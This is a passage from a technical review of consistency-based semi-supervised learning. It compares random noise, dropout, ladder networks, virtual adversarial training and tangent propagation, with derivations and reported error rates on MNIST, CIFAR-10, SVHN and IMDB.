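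They checked the prediction on four networks and found average lengths within 10 percent of it, even for subspaces with a hundredth of the full dimension. They did not measure single random directions, where the lengths vary much more. For a flat boundary and CIFAR-10's dimension, half of all random lines through an image must travel more than 82 times the shortest distance to reach the boundary. In one ImageNet example, where $\sqrt{D}$ is about 400, the random noise that changed a network's prediction from cauliflower to artichoke was plainly visible.

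A larger weight $\lambda$ can make up for part of this weakness. For one output and very small perturbations, random vectors of length $\varepsilon$ give an average penalty of $\varepsilon^2\|\nabla f\|^2/D$, while the worst vector of that length gives $\varepsilon^2\|\nabla f\|^2$. These differ by a constant factor of $D = 3{,}072$, so multiplying $\lambda$ by that factor would make up the difference. But a larger weight doesn't move the noise any further from the photograph. If the classifier is flat at the photograph and changes sharply a short distance away in one direction, short noise will almost never reach that change. Noise long enough to reach it also changes the image in 3,071 other directions, and the result may no longer look like a horse.

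### Noise inside the network

The pseudo-ensemble framework of Bachman and colleagues covers noise on both the input and the hidden layers. Input noise is a special case of hidden-layer noise, because one can add a first layer that copies the image and perturb that layer.

However, noise on a hidden layer smooths the network differently from pixel noise. Let $h$ be the list of activations in a hidden layer and $g$ the part of the network above it. Small noise on $h$ penalises the Jacobian of $g$ with respect to $h$, but the layers below can still be very sensitive to the pixels. A small change in $h$ may also correspond to a large, organised change in the image. If a hidden unit responds to ears, switching it off resembles covering the horse's ears, which pixel noise would practically never do.

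Dropout is noise of this kind. It sets each activation $h_j$ to zero with probability $\delta$ and otherwise divides it by $1-\delta$, so the average stays the same and the variance is $\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}h_j^2$. Inserting this into the covariance formula gives

$$\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\sum_j h_j^2\,\Big\|\frac{\partial g}{\partial h_j}\Big\|^2.$$

With the usual $\delta$ = 0.5, the fraction equals 1. The formula is only a rough guide here, because removing half of a layer is a large perturbation.

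A unit with zero activation receives no noise and adds nothing to the penalty. Wager and colleagues concluded that dropout should suit features that are rare but informative. They simulated data with 50 informative features, each active 4 percent of the time, and 1,000 useless ones. On test examples with an active informative feature, accuracy was 73 percent with dropout and 66 percent with a ridge penalty.

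Noise can also be added to the weights. Athiwaratkun and colleagues showed that this penalises the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, which favours solutions where small changes in the weights have little effect on the outputs. On CIFAR-10, networks trained with the Π-model had lower error over a wider range of weights than supervised networks, but only along lines between the weights at two stages of training. Along the directions of steepest increase in the loss, the range was about the same. The researchers suggest this is because training used only random perturbations.

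In *Semi-Supervised Learning with Variational Bayesian Inference and Maximum Uncertainty Regularization* (2021), Do, Tran and Venkatesh argue that Gaussian noise and dropout smooth the classifier only near each example, not in the gaps between examples. They added weight noise to Mean Teacher, a consistency method whose targets come from a running average of the network's past weights, and its error on CIFAR-10 fell by 2 to 2.7 percentage points. They then added a loss that uses gradients to find the most uncertain point within a set distance of each image, which brought the total reduction to between 3 and 4.5 points. This further improvement is also evidence for choosing the direction of a perturbation deliberately.

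### Semi-supervised methods built on noise

Between 2014 and 2016, several groups obtained large gains from noise without image augmentation. The table gives test errors in percent.

| Method | Source of randomness | Data and labels | Labels only | With unlabelled images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-ensembles | Dropout, Gaussian noise on inputs and biases | MNIST, 100 | 22.89 | 10.79 |
| Ladder network | Gaussian noise in every layer | MNIST, 100 | 21.74 | 1.06 |
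| Ladder network, top-layer loss only | Gaussian noise in every layer | CIFAR-10, 4,000 | 23.33 | 20.40 |
| Sajjadi and colleagues | Dropout, random pooling | MNIST, 100 | 5.44 | 0.76 |
| Π-model | Gaussian input noise, dropout | CIFAR-10, 4,000 | 35.56 | 16.55 |

The pseudo-ensemble comparison is unusually well controlled, because both runs used the same network and noise and differed only in the loss on unlabelled images. But with 100 labels, that loss also rewarded confident predictions, so smoothing may not explain the whole gain. With 600 labels, Bachman and colleagues used a loss without this reward, and the error still fell from 7.59 to 2.44 percent.

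Rasmus, Valpola and colleagues (2015), in *Semi-Supervised Learning with Ladder Networks*, compared activations at every layer, not only the outputs. Their network processes each image twice, once without noise and once with Gaussian noise added to the input and to every layer. A second network, the decoder, estimates the clean activations from the noisy ones, starting at the top layer and working down. At each layer it combines its reconstruction of the layer above with the noisy activations of the same layer, which arrive through a lateral connection. The loss is the squared error of these reconstructions plus the usual loss on labelled images.

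To remove noise well, the decoder has to learn which activations are common. If an activation follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation 1, and the noise has standard deviation 0.3, the best estimate moves the noisy value about 8 percent of the way towards $\mu$. Since $\mu$ depends on the layer above, denoising encourages the network to learn high-level features that predict low-level ones, which flatness alone does not.

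Pezeshki, Fan and colleagues (2015), in *Deconstructing the Ladder Network Architecture*, removed the components one at a time, using MNIST with 100 labels. The full network had an error of 1.09 percent. Restricting the noise to the input raised this to 1.86 percent, so noise in the hidden layers helped somewhat. A version with noise and reconstruction only at the input also had an error of 1.86 percent, but removing its lateral connections raised this to 16.39 percent. Most of the ladder network's advantage therefore depended on how it removed noise, so its results are weak evidence that adding noise makes predictions smooth. On CIFAR-10, where Rasmus and colleagues kept only the loss at the top layer, the gain was under three percentage points.

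The other two results also involve more than plain noise. Sajjadi and colleagues used a pooling method that divides the image into randomly sized regions when it reduces the resolution. Laine and Aila pointed out that this stretches the image locally and acts like a powerful augmentation. Their Π-model combined Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.15 on the input with 50 percent dropout at two points in the network, and their results don't separate the effects of the two. The input noise has a length of about 8.3 on a CIFAR-10 image but moves the image only about 0.15 along any fixed direction, so dropout may well account for most of the combined effect.

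How much augmentation adds to random noise seems to depend on the images. On SVHN with 1,000 labels, the Π-model reduced the error from 20.47 to 5.43 percent without augmentation, and small shifts lowered it only to 4.82 percent. On CIFAR-10, shifts and mirror flips lowered the error by a further 4.2 percentage points. FixMatch later reached a far lower error on CIFAR-10 with the same number of labels as the Π-model.

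### When noise is the right choice

If the noise covariance $\Sigma$ matches that of the noise in real inputs, the consistency loss estimates how much that noise will change the model's predictions in deployment. Reducing this change is then worthwhile in itself, even if it does little to spread labels between distant examples.

Ghosh and Thiery expect isotropic noise to work poorly in general, because it does not depend on the data manifold. But they note that speckle often contaminates medical scans, and that adding artificial speckle during training can reduce overfitting. Speckle is a grainy pattern, found in ultrasound and other images, that gets stronger with brightness. If its standard deviation is proportional to brightness, a pixel of brightness 0.8 needs noise with 16 times the variance of a pixel of brightness 0.2. Isotropic noise would be too strong in dark regions and too weak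 in bright ones. If the speckle's texture differs between healthy and diseased tissue, however, training the classifier to ignore it would remove useful information.

Noise is also a reasonable choice when nobody knows a transformation that preserves the label. Rasmus and colleagues obtained their 1.06 percent error on a version of MNIST in which methods may not use the pixels' arrangement, which rules out shifts and rotations. The columns in many tables of measurements also have no spatial order, so there is nothing to shift or rotate.

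## How does an adversarial perturbation choose its direction, and does it beat random noise?

Random noise rarely moves an image far in the direction the classifier is most sensitive to. An adversarial perturbation lies entirely in that direction, which can be computed from the classifier's derivatives. One gradient is enough to find it when the image has a label, but the corresponding gradient is zero when there is no label, so virtual adversarial training (VAT) uses second derivatives.

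### With a label and without one

Label-based adversarial training starts from the ordinary loss on a labelled image, $-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$. The gradient of this loss with respect to the image, $g$, points in the direction that raises the loss fastest. If the perturbation may have length $\varepsilon$, a good approximation to the worst one is

$$r = \varepsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|}.$$

If the limit applies to each colour value separately, the perturbation becomes $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$, which changes every value by the same amount. Training then pushes the network to give the correct class a high probability on $x + r$ as well as on $x$.

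VAT looks instead for the perturbation that changes the model's current prediction most. Miyato and colleagues call this direction "virtual" because the prediction is used in place of the missing label.

The two methods differ most when the classifier is wrong, because label-based training corrects the mistake on the perturbed copy while VAT reinforces it. Miyato and colleagues defend using the prediction in place of the label by arguing that it should be close to the true class probabilities when there are many labelled examples. That is reasonable, but the argument is weakest in semi-supervised learning, where VAT is most useful, because there are few labelled examples.

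### Why the first derivative is zero

The KL divergence between the prediction at $x$ and the prediction at $x + r$, written $\mathrm{KL}(r)$, is zero when $r = 0$ and never negative, so $r = 0$ is a minimum and the gradient there is zero. Moving the image in the right direction would usually lower the label-based loss, so that loss has no minimum at $r = 0$ and its gradient there is useful.

The first term of a Taylor expansion that tells us anything about $\mathrm{KL}(r)$ is therefore the second-order one:

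$$\mathrm{KL}(r) \approx \tfrac12\, r^\top H\, r,$$

where $H$, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the divergence at $r = 0$. An eigenvector of $H$ is a direction that multiplication by $H$ stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue $\mu$ is the stretching factor. A perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ along an eigenvector changes the prediction by $\tfrac12\varepsilon^2\mu$. No perturbation of that length does more than the one along the top eigenvector, which has the largest eigenvalue, $\mu_1$.

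For a CIFAR-10 image, $H$ has 3,072 rows and 3,072 columns, or about 9.4 million entries. Computing its eigenvectors directly takes a number of operations that grows with the cube of 3,072, around 29 billion, and training would have to repeat this for every image at every step. VAT never writes $H$ down. For each image it does the following:

1. Draw a random direction $d$ of length one.
2. Move the image by $\xi d$, where $\xi$ is tiny (Miyato and colleagues used one millionth), and compute the gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(r)$ at that point. Because the gradient at $r = 0$ is zero, the result is approximately $\xi H d$.
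3. Rescale this gradient to length $\varepsilon$. This is the perturbation $r$.
4. Hold $r$ and the prediction at $x$ fixed, and change the weights so as to reduce the divergence between the predictions at $x$ and at $x + r$.

The second step estimates a second derivative from the difference between two gradients, one of which is known to be zero. It is also one round of power iteration, a standard method that finds a top eigenvector by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the matrix. A random direction $d$ is a mixture of all the eigenvectors, and multiplying by $H$ scales each part by its eigenvalue. If $d$ has equal parts of two eigenvectors with eigenvalues 4 and 1, then $Hd$ has them in the ratio 4 to 1, and about 94 percent of its squared length lies along the first. The method fails only if $d$ is exactly perpendicular to the top eigenvector.

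In the fourth step, $r$ also depends on the weights, so the complete gradient would include a term for that dependence. Miyato and colleagues found in 2015 that this term was volatile and that leaving it out gave lower error on new data.

With one power iteration, each VAT training step needs three backward passes: one for the labelled loss, one to find the perturbation's direction and one for the consistency loss. With $n$ iterations, it needs $n + 2$. Random perturbation training (RPT) doesn't search for a direction and needs only two, so VAT with one iteration uses 50% more backward passes than RPT.

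### An eigenvector has no sign

*The Adversarial Attack and Detection under the Fisher Information Metric* (2018) points out that an eigenvector doesn't determine which way to move along its line, because reversing it leaves $r^\top H r$ unchanged. In VAT, the random starting vector sets which way the image moves, so about half of all perturbations make the classifier more confident in its prediction.

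Reversing a very small perturbation makes no difference to the divergence, but reversing a larger one does. Suppose a logistic classifier gives a photograph of a horse 0.9 for horse and 0.1 for deer, and a perturbation shifts the log-odds by 2. If the shift is towards the decision boundary, the horse probability falls to 0.55 and the divergence is 0.294. If it is away from the boundary, the probability rises to 0.985 and the divergence is 0.110. The second-order formula gives 0.18 for both. Virtual adversarial training (VAT), as usually implemented, therefore finds the most sensitive line through each image but not which direction along it is worse, so its perturbation can be slightly weaker than the worst-case one in its definition.

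### A worked example with two inputs

Let a logistic classifier have two inputs and weights $\beta = (3, 1)$, and consider a point where the probability of class 1 is 0.5. For this model the gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(r)$ has a simple form, $(p(r) - 0.5)\,\beta$, where $p(r)$ is the probability after the perturbation. At $r = 0$ it is zero, as expected. The Hessian is

$$H = p(1-p)\,\beta\beta^\top = 0.25\begin{pmatrix} 9 & 3 \\ 3 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2.25 & 0.75 \\ 0.75 & 0.25 \end{pmatrix}.$$

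It has eigenvalue 2.5 along (3, 1) and eigenvalue 0 along (1, −3). Moving along (1, −3) has no effect because the contributions from the two input changes cancel.

Suppose the random start is (0, 1), which is a poor guess, and the tiny step has length 0.001. The probability rises from 0.5 to 0.50025, so the gradient is 0.00025 × (3, 1), or (0.00075, 0.00025). Rescaling it to length $\varepsilon = 0.2$ gives (0.190, 0.063). One iteration finds the top eigenvector exactly, and would do so from any start except (1, −3) or its opposite.

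The approximate penalty for this perturbation is ½ × 0.2² × 2.5 = 0.05. The exact divergence is 0.049, with the probability moving from 0.5 to 0.653. A random perturbation of the same length, at an angle $\varphi$ to (3, 1), has a penalty of $0.05\cos^2\varphi$, which averages 0.025 over all angles, half the adversarial penalty.

If the point had the label 1, the gradient of the label-based loss would be −0.5 × (3, 1), and the perturbation would be (−0.190, −0.063). It would lie on the same line, but a label-based perturbation always points towards the wrong class. Here it would lower the probability of class 1 to 0.347.

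As with random noise, the penalty is largest near the decision boundary. At a point where the classifier gives class 1 a probability of 0.99, the adversarial penalty is only 0.002. VAT therefore also pushes boundaries out of crowded regions. Miyato and colleagues illustrated this with 8 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled points in a plane. Early in training, the boundary cut through clusters, and the penalty was high for the points beside it. As training went on, the boundary moved out of the clusters, and the classifier came to give points in the same cluster the same prediction.

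### The top eigenvalue against the trace

With more inputs, the adversarial direction has a much larger advantage. A random perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ in $D$ dimensions has an average penalty of

$$\tfrac12\,\varepsilon^2\,\frac{\mathrm{tr}(H)}{D},$$

where the trace is the sum of the eigenvalues. VAT's penalty is $\tfrac12\varepsilon^2\mu_1$. Random noise therefore penalises the average eigenvalue and VAT penalises the largest.

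How far apart these are depends on how many eigenvalues differ from zero. For the KL divergence, $H$ is the Fisher information matrix of the prediction with respect to the input,

$$H = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{1}{p_k}\,\nabla p_k\,\nabla p_k^\top,$$

where $p_k$ is the probability of class $k$ and $K$ is the number of classes. Tron, Fioresi and colleagues (2024), in *Cartan moving frames and the data manifolds*, proved that this matrix has rank at most $K - 1$, which means that at most $K - 1$ of its eigenvalues differ from zero. Each class contributes only one gradient, and the $K$ gradients add up to zero because the probabilities always add up to one. In a CIFAR-10 classifier, at least 3,063 of the 3,072 independent directions around any image thus have no second-order effect on the prediction.

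A lower bound follows directly. The trace is a sum of at most $K - 1$ positive eigenvalues, none larger than $\mu_1$, so it is at most $(K-1)\mu_1$. Dividing VAT's penalty by the average random penalty gives

$$\frac{\mu_1}{\mathrm{tr}(H)/D} \;\ge\; \frac{D}{K-1} = \frac{3072}{9} \approx 341.$$

For perturbations of equal length, VAT's penalty on a CIFAR-10 image is at least 341 times the average penalty from random noise, and 3,072 times if only one eigenvalue is nonzero. In the two-input example, the formula gives 2, matching the earlier calculation. The figure of 341 is derived from the rank theorem, not measured, and assumes that the perturbation follows the top eigenvector and is small enough for the second-order approximation to hold. The guaranteed factor shrinks as classes are added, falling to 31 for 100 classes and images of the same size.

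Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) reached a similar result from another starting point in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*. They studied adversarial training that compares the network's raw scores, before conversion to probabilities, on clean and perturbed images. They proved that finding the perturbation by repeated gradient steps amounts to power iteration on the network's Jacobian, so training penalises the Jacobian's largest singular value, the greatest factor by which it can stretch a small change. They compared this penalty, which acts around the data, with penalties on the size of the weights, which limit the network's sensitivity everywhere. A good classifier is nearly constant within each class and changes sharply between classes, so a limit that applies everywhere acts mostly on those sharp transitions, in regions that may contain no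 data.

*Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) computes the top eigenvector exactly. Because $H$ has low rank, the method can replace it with a $K \times K$ matrix that has the same non-zero eigenvalues. For CIFAR-10 this matrix is only 10 by 10, but building it takes one gradient per class, whereas VAT needs a single gradient. The method uses labels to train classifiers that resist attack, so the paper's accuracy results have little bearing on unlabelled data. But its measurements of $\mu_1$ show how unevenly VAT's penalty might affect different images. In a network that had undergone standard adversarial training, $\mu_1$ was above 0.14 for half of the CIFAR-10 images and at most 0.01 for a third of them, so a penalty proportional to $\mu_1$ would act almost entirely on the first group.

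### RPT and VAT on images

A larger penalty doesn't necessarily make a classifier more accurate. Miyato and colleagues tested whether it does by training the same networks with RPT and with VAT. The semi-supervised runs on SVHN and CIFAR-10 used no image augmentation. The table gives test errors in percent.

| Dataset | Labels | RPT | VAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 6.81 | 1.36 |
| MNIST | 1,000 | 1.58 | 1.27 |
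| SVHN | 1,000 | 8.41 | 6.83 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,000 | 18.56 | 14.87 |
| MNIST | all 60,000 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| CIFAR-10 | all 50,000 | 6.30 | 5.81 |

VAT had a lower error than RPT in every row. With 100 labels on MNIST, it made a fifth as many mistakes. On SVHN and on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, it made about 20% fewer. With 1,000 MNIST labels, the difference was only 0.31 percentage points, and the standard deviation of RPT's error over three runs was 0.54, so this row is weak evidence that VAT is better. RPT was also less reliable. With 100 MNIST labels, the standard deviation of its error was 1.30, compared with 0.03 for VAT.

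Random noise still achieved about half of VAT's improvement where the comparison includes a baseline. With all the labels, the same networks without either penalty had errors of 1.11 percent on MNIST and 6.67 percent on CIFAR-10. RPT achieved 57 percent of VAT's improvement over that baseline on MNIST and 43 percent on CIFAR-10. For the semi-supervised runs on SVHN and CIFAR-10, Miyato and colleagues listed no result for the same network trained on the labels alone, so RPT's improvement there can't be calculated.

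The supervised MNIST runs also include adversarial training that uses the labels to find its perturbations. Its error was 0.71 percent with a limit on the perturbation's length and 0.79 percent with a limit on each pixel. VAT found its perturbations without the labels and did at least as well, with an error of 0.64 percent. The difference is hardly more than the variation between runs.

In the supervised MNIST comparison, Miyato and colleagues searched for the best perturbation length separately for each method, between 1 and 50 for RPT and between 0.05 and 5 for VAT. RPT still did worse, even though its random perturbations could be longer to make up for their less effective directions. For somebody choosing between the methods, this is a fairer test than using the same length for both. The bound of 341 does assume equal lengths, which is also how the two methods are often described.

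The 2015 paper by Miyato and colleagues includes a smaller test with visible decision boundaries. They drew 16 labelled points from two curves in a plane, either two interlocking half-moons or two circles, and embedded the plane in a 100-dimensional space. On average, only 2 percent of a random perturbation's squared length lies in the plane. Noise gave the intended boundary for the moons but not for the circles, and dropout did the reverse. Adversarial training and VAT gave the intended boundary for both. With only 16 points, all labelled, the experiment is weak evidence about learning from unlabelled data, but it shows that noise can fail on a problem that is simple once the right two dimensions are known.

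### The same comparison on text

In *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) repeated the comparison on written reviews. A word can't change by a small amount, so they perturbed the word embeddings, the lists of numbers the network uses to represent words. They first rescaled the embeddings to a standard size, because the network could otherwise have made the perturbations negligible by making the embeddings very large.

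Their main task was to decide whether an IMDB film review was favourable, with 25,000 labelled and 50,000 unlabelled reviews.

| Method | Reviews used for the penalty | Test error (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | none | 7.39 |
| Random noise | labelled | 7.20 |
| Random noise | labelled and unlabelled | 6.78 |
| Label-based adversarial | labelled | 6.21 |
| VAT | labelled and unlabelled | 5.91 |

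Label-based adversarial training had a lower error than training with random noise, even though the noise method used three times as many reviews. In this experiment, the choice of direction mattered more than the unlabelled data. The unlabelled data did help VAT stay resistant to adversarial perturbations on new reviews, whereas label-based training eventually overfitted and became less resistant.

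The average review has 239 words, and each word is represented by 256 numbers, so the input has about 61,000 dimensions. With only two classes, the bound derived above puts VAT's penalty at 61,000 times that of random noise of equal length. Yet noise achieved about two fifths of VAT's reduction in error, so the ratio of the penalties is a poor guide to how much more VAT reduces error.

The trained embeddings suggest what the adversarial direction added over random noise. The network was first trained to predict the next word in a text, which places "good" and "bad" close together because they fit the same sentences. "Good" was still the fourth-nearest word to "bad" after training with random noise, but it was the 36th after VAT. A perturbation that turns "good" into "bad" reverses the verdict of a review, so an adversarial search finds perturbations of this kind, while random noise in 61,000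 dimensions would almost never produce one.

On topic classification of Wikipedia pages, with 560,000 labels and no unlabelled examples, the error was 0.90 percent without perturbation, 0.85 percent with random noise and 0.76 percent with VAT. But on Rotten Tomatoes, a set of short snippets from film reviews, VAT raised the error from 17.9 to 19.1 percent. Label-based adversarial training lowered it from 17.9 to 16.8 percent, and combining the two methods lowered it to 16.6 percent. Training used fewer than 10,000 labelled snippets and nearly eight million unlabelled reviews. The researchers suspect that the consistency loss outweighed the labelled loss, so training favoured stable predictions over correct ones.

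### Adversarial choices among image transformations

Suzuki and Sato (2020), in *Adversarial Transformations for Semi-Supervised Learning*, also compared adversarial and random perturbations, using image transformations as well as added noise. The adversarial version used VAT's search to choose the transformation's parameters, such as the six numbers that define a combined shift, rotation, stretch and shear, and added adversarial noise. The random version drew the parameters at random within the same limits and added random noise. The adversarial version had an error of 11.70 percent on CIFAR-10, against 12.71 percent for the random one, and 3.10 against 6.06 percent on SVHN.

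With so few parameters, much less of a random choice's length should go into directions that have little effect than it does among 3,072 colour values. The gap between random and adversarial choices was indeed modest on CIFAR-10, but on SVHN the adversarial choice halved the error. It's unclear from this experiment how much of the difference came from the transformations, because the noise changed too.

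### Is the direction itself responsible?

Miyato and colleagues proposed two explanations for VAT's advantage: VAT smooths the classifier where it is most sensitive, and random perturbations make training noisier. If only one eigenvalue is nonzero, the penalty from a random perturbation depends on the square of a single random component, and the penalty's standard deviation is about 1.4 times its average. Roughly a quarter of random directions then have less than a tenth of the average penalty, so they contribute almost nothing to training. VAT's penalty hardly varies, since nearly every random start leads to the same line.

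To separate the two explanations, they measured how much the gradient of the penalty varied during training. On MNIST, the gradient varied up to three times as much for RPT as for VAT, relative to its average. Averaging nine random perturbations should cut this variation to a third, so they gave RPT nine perturbations per image at every update. They also tuned the weight of RPT's penalty, which worked best at 7, and kept VAT's at 1. Both methods used perturbations of length 2. At the start of training, RPT's gradients then varied no more than VAT's, but its test error was still higher. By the count above, RPT also used ten backward passes per update, compared with three for VAT.

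The result rules out both noisy gradients as the whole explanation and a shortage of computation. It less clearly rules out a difference in strength. For very small perturbations, a larger weight can make up for the weaker penalty of random noise. On MNIST images with a single non-zero eigenvalue, that weight would be 784, the number of pixels. The best weight was only 7, so either the second-order approximation describes at least one of the methods poorly at a perturbation length of 2, or very large weights cause other problems.

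But a larger weight doesn't make the noise move an image any further in the sensitive direction. Noise of length 2 typically moves an MNIST image only 0.07 in that direction, while a VAT perturbation of the same length moves it 2. To match that, the noise would need a length of about 56, twice that of a completely white image if pixel values run from 0 to 1, and it would hide any digit. This difference seems the most likely reason for VAT's advantage.

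However, the evidence for this is incomplete, because Miyato and colleagues didn't report a run that gave RPT long noise, a tuned weight and several perturbations per image together. In the main comparison, RPT could use long noise, but it had a weight of 1 and one perturbation per image. In the nine-perturbation test, it had a tuned weight, but the noise had a length of only 2. That test also used MNIST with all its labels, so a semi-supervised version on CIFAR-10 would be more informative.

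### Why more power iterations did not help

One power iteration is a crude approximation, but using more did not improve the result. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, Miyato and colleagues measured errors of 14.18, 14.19 and 14.25 percent with one, two and four iterations, using a larger network than in the comparison with RPT. They concluded that the largest eigenvalue must be far larger than the second.

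The rank theorem suggests a simpler explanation for why one iteration works. Multiplying the random start by $H$ removes its components along eigenvectors with zero eigenvalues, which span at least 3,063 of the 3,072 dimensions. The rest lies in at most nine dimensions, all of which affect the prediction. If the nine eigenvalues were equal, every direction within those dimensions would give the same penalty, and a second iteration would change nothing. If the start is spread evenly over the nine eigenvectors, the penalty after one iteration is at least about two thirds of its maximum, whatever the eigenvalues are. One iteration can therefore succeed whether one eigenvalue dominates or several are similar.

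Extra iterations also refine only the direction in which the classifier is most sensitive at the image itself. They don't search for the worst point at distance $\varepsilon$, where the classifier may behave quite differently. Taking several gradient steps outwards from the image might find a worse perturbation, but the test of extra iterations didn't measure whether training on it would help.

An adversarial direction can be no better than the network that computes it. *Advancing Real-World Parking Slot Detection with Large-Scale Dataset and Semi-Supervised Baseline* (2025) describes a system with two networks, a student that learns directly from gradients and a teacher that supplies its targets. Earlier work used the teacher to find the adversarial direction, but the student sometimes found a better one, especially early in training. The system therefore uses each network to compute a perturbation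 of internal features, rather than pixels, and keeps the one that changes the predictions more. *Semi-Supervised Learning for Lensed Quasar Detection* (2025) uses VAT to look for quasars whose light a foreground galaxy has bent, a task with very few labelled examples. It reports that VAT was easier to train than an alternative that learned to compress the images and then classified the compressed versions.

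### How long should the perturbation be?

VAT has two settings, the perturbation length $\varepsilon$ and the weight of the consistency loss. For small perturbations, the penalty is proportional to the weight times $\varepsilon^2$, so doubling the length has the same effect as multiplying the weight by four. Miyato and colleagues therefore kept the weight at 1 and tuned only the length. This relation no longer holds for large perturbations, so both settings are worth tuning if there is enough computing power.

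The perturbations that worked best were long enough to visibly damage the images. Miyato and colleagues displayed adversarial images generated by their networks at the end of training. At low values of $\varepsilon$, a person could hardly tell them from the originals. At the value with the lowest validation error on CIFAR-10, they were "on the verge of total corruption". Longer perturbations raised the error again, which the researchers attribute to smoothing the classifier over images that look unnatural.

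VAT works best when its perturbation is large enough to make the picture barely recognisable, although the eigenvector calculation that chooses the direction is exact only for perturbations too small to see. This fits poorly with the usual account of VAT as a penalty on tiny changes. Local smoothness in the strict sense, a small Jacobian at each image, is at most part of what such training produces.

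$\varepsilon$ alone doesn't measure how damaged an image is. In Suzuki and Sato's CIFAR-10 experiments, the adversarial perturbation had a length of 6. The same experiments also added Gaussian noise to the training images as a routine precaution. This noise was as strong as the Π-model's and longer than the adversarial perturbation, at about 8.3, but it was spread over every direction.

When Suzuki and Sato raised $\varepsilon$ from 6 to 10, VAT's error rose from 13.68 to 14.31 percent. They explain that a long perturbation can move an image across the true boundary between classes. The consistency loss then trains the model to make the same prediction for an image of a horse and for a perturbed version that no longer shows one. If the perturbation is short, two images of the same class may be too far apart for their neighbourhoods to meet, so nothing makes their predictions agree.

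Suzuki and Sato partly avoided this problem by starting $\varepsilon$ near zero and raising it gradually to 10 over 400,000 training steps. VAT compares the original image only with points at exactly distance $\varepsilon$, so a constant $\varepsilon$ leaves out the shorter distances. Raising it gradually meant that training covered those first. The error fell to 13.26 percent, lower than with a constant length of either 6 or 10.

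The right length $\varepsilon$ also varies between datasets. Suzuki and Sato used 6 for CIFAR-10 but 1 for SVHN, though the images were scaled differently. There is no formula for $\varepsilon$, and it can't be chosen by minimising the consistency loss on unlabelled images, because that loss is lowest when $\varepsilon$ is zero. Miyato and colleagues chose it using 1,000 labelled validation images for each dataset, which for SVHN was as many labelled images as the network had for training.

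## What do image augmentations do that small pixel changes cannot?

Random noise and VAT both limit how much an image may change by pixel distance, so they share label propagation's problem that pixel distance is a poor guide to content. For example, a picture of CIFAR-10's size, with colour values from 0 to 1, might show a white vertical bar four pixels wide on a black background. Shifting the bar four pixels to the right changes eight columns, or 768 colour values, by 1 each, so the shifted picture is √768, or about 27.7, away from the original. Deleting the bar changes only four columns, which gives a distance of about 19.6. A classifier that is smooth across all pictures within the larger distance would therefore have to treat the bar and the empty picture alike.

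Image augmentation defines an image's neighbours by a list of transformations instead of a distance. If the list includes shifts, an image of a bar on an empty background has as a neighbour the same image with the bar moved clear of its original position. The empty background alone is not a neighbour, even though it is closer in pixel distance. The consistency loss stays the same, while "local" changes from a small ball around the image to a set of pictures that may lie far apart but should share a label.

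### Tangent propagation

The idea of building such knowledge into a network is older than consistency training. In 1991, Simard, Victorri and colleagues, in *Tangent Prop*, used the derivatives of transformations. Let $s(\alpha, x)$ be the image $x$ rotated by an angle $\alpha$. As $\alpha$ changes, the rotated image traces a curve through the space of all images. The tangent vector

$$t = \frac{\partial s(\alpha, x)}{\partial \alpha}\bigg|_{\alpha = 0}$$

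is the direction in which the curve leaves the original. To compute it, they rotated the image by a tiny angle, subtracted the original pixel by pixel and divided by the angle. They also blurred the images slightly, because brightness in a pixel image jumps from one pixel to the next and has no proper derivative.

If $J$ is the classifier's Jacobian at $x$, the classifier's outputs change at the rate $Jt$ as the rotation begins. Tangent propagation adds the penalty $\|Jt\|^2$ to the ordinary loss. This penalty is the earlier formula for small noise, $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma J^\top J)$, with all the noise along $t$. Computing it requires no labels, although Simard and colleagues applied it to labelled examples.

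Tangent vectors can also be added together, so if the outputs don't change under small horizontal or vertical shifts, they don't change under small diagonal ones either. Combinations of six tangent vectors, for two shifts, rotation, scaling and two kinds of stretching, cover every small linear change of an image's coordinates.

Simard and colleagues argued that the obvious alternative, training on distorted copies, was inefficient because a slightly distorted copy adds very little information to the original. They tested this by teaching a network a function of one input with three flat stretches. Training on several points per stretch took 8,000 passes through the data to reach stable performance. With one point per stretch and a penalty on the slope there, training took 1,300 passes, and each pass took less computation, so training was about ten times as fast. Later image methods nevertheless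 went back to distorted copies because a tangent vector approximates only small distortions well.

### Learning the directions from data

Tangent propagation requires a person to name the transformations. In 2011, Rifai, Dauphin and colleagues, in *The Manifold Tangent Classifier*, extracted the directions from unlabelled inputs instead. Their method has three steps:

1. Train an auto-encoder, a network that turns each input into a list of features and then reconstructs the input from them. A penalty on the Jacobian of the features discourages them from responding to any change in the input.
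2. At each training example, find the few input directions to which the features still respond most strongly.
3. Train a classifier with the tangent propagation penalty along those directions.

The first step works because its two aims conflict. The features have to differ between two similar training images to reconstruct both correctly, while the penalty suppresses their response to other changes in the input. The features therefore stay sensitive to the directions in which real examples vary, which should lie roughly along the data manifold.

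Rifai and colleagues reported record results on several datasets among methods that use no domain-specific knowledge. In some cases their classifier beat convolutional networks, whose design builds in some knowledge about images. But the method still assumes that the class stays the same along most of the learned directions. The auto-encoder can't test this assumption, because it learns how inputs vary without regard to which variations affect the class.

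### How far a tangent vector reaches

Both methods control the classifier's slope at the image itself. Whether this also makes the classifier stable under a shift of several pixels depends on how closely a straight step along the tangent vector matches the real shift. Ghosh and Thiery point out that the two match closely only for very small shifts.

Vertical stripes show why. Let the brightness at horizontal position $u$ be $\sin(ku)$ with $k = 2\pi/8$, so that the stripes repeat every eight pixels. A true shift by $v$ pixels gives $\sin(ku - kv)$. The tangent step gives

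$$\sin(ku) - kv\cos(ku) = \sqrt{1 + k^2v^2}\;\sin\big(ku - \arctan(kv)\big).$$

The result is still a pattern of stripes, but it has too much contrast and has not moved far enough.

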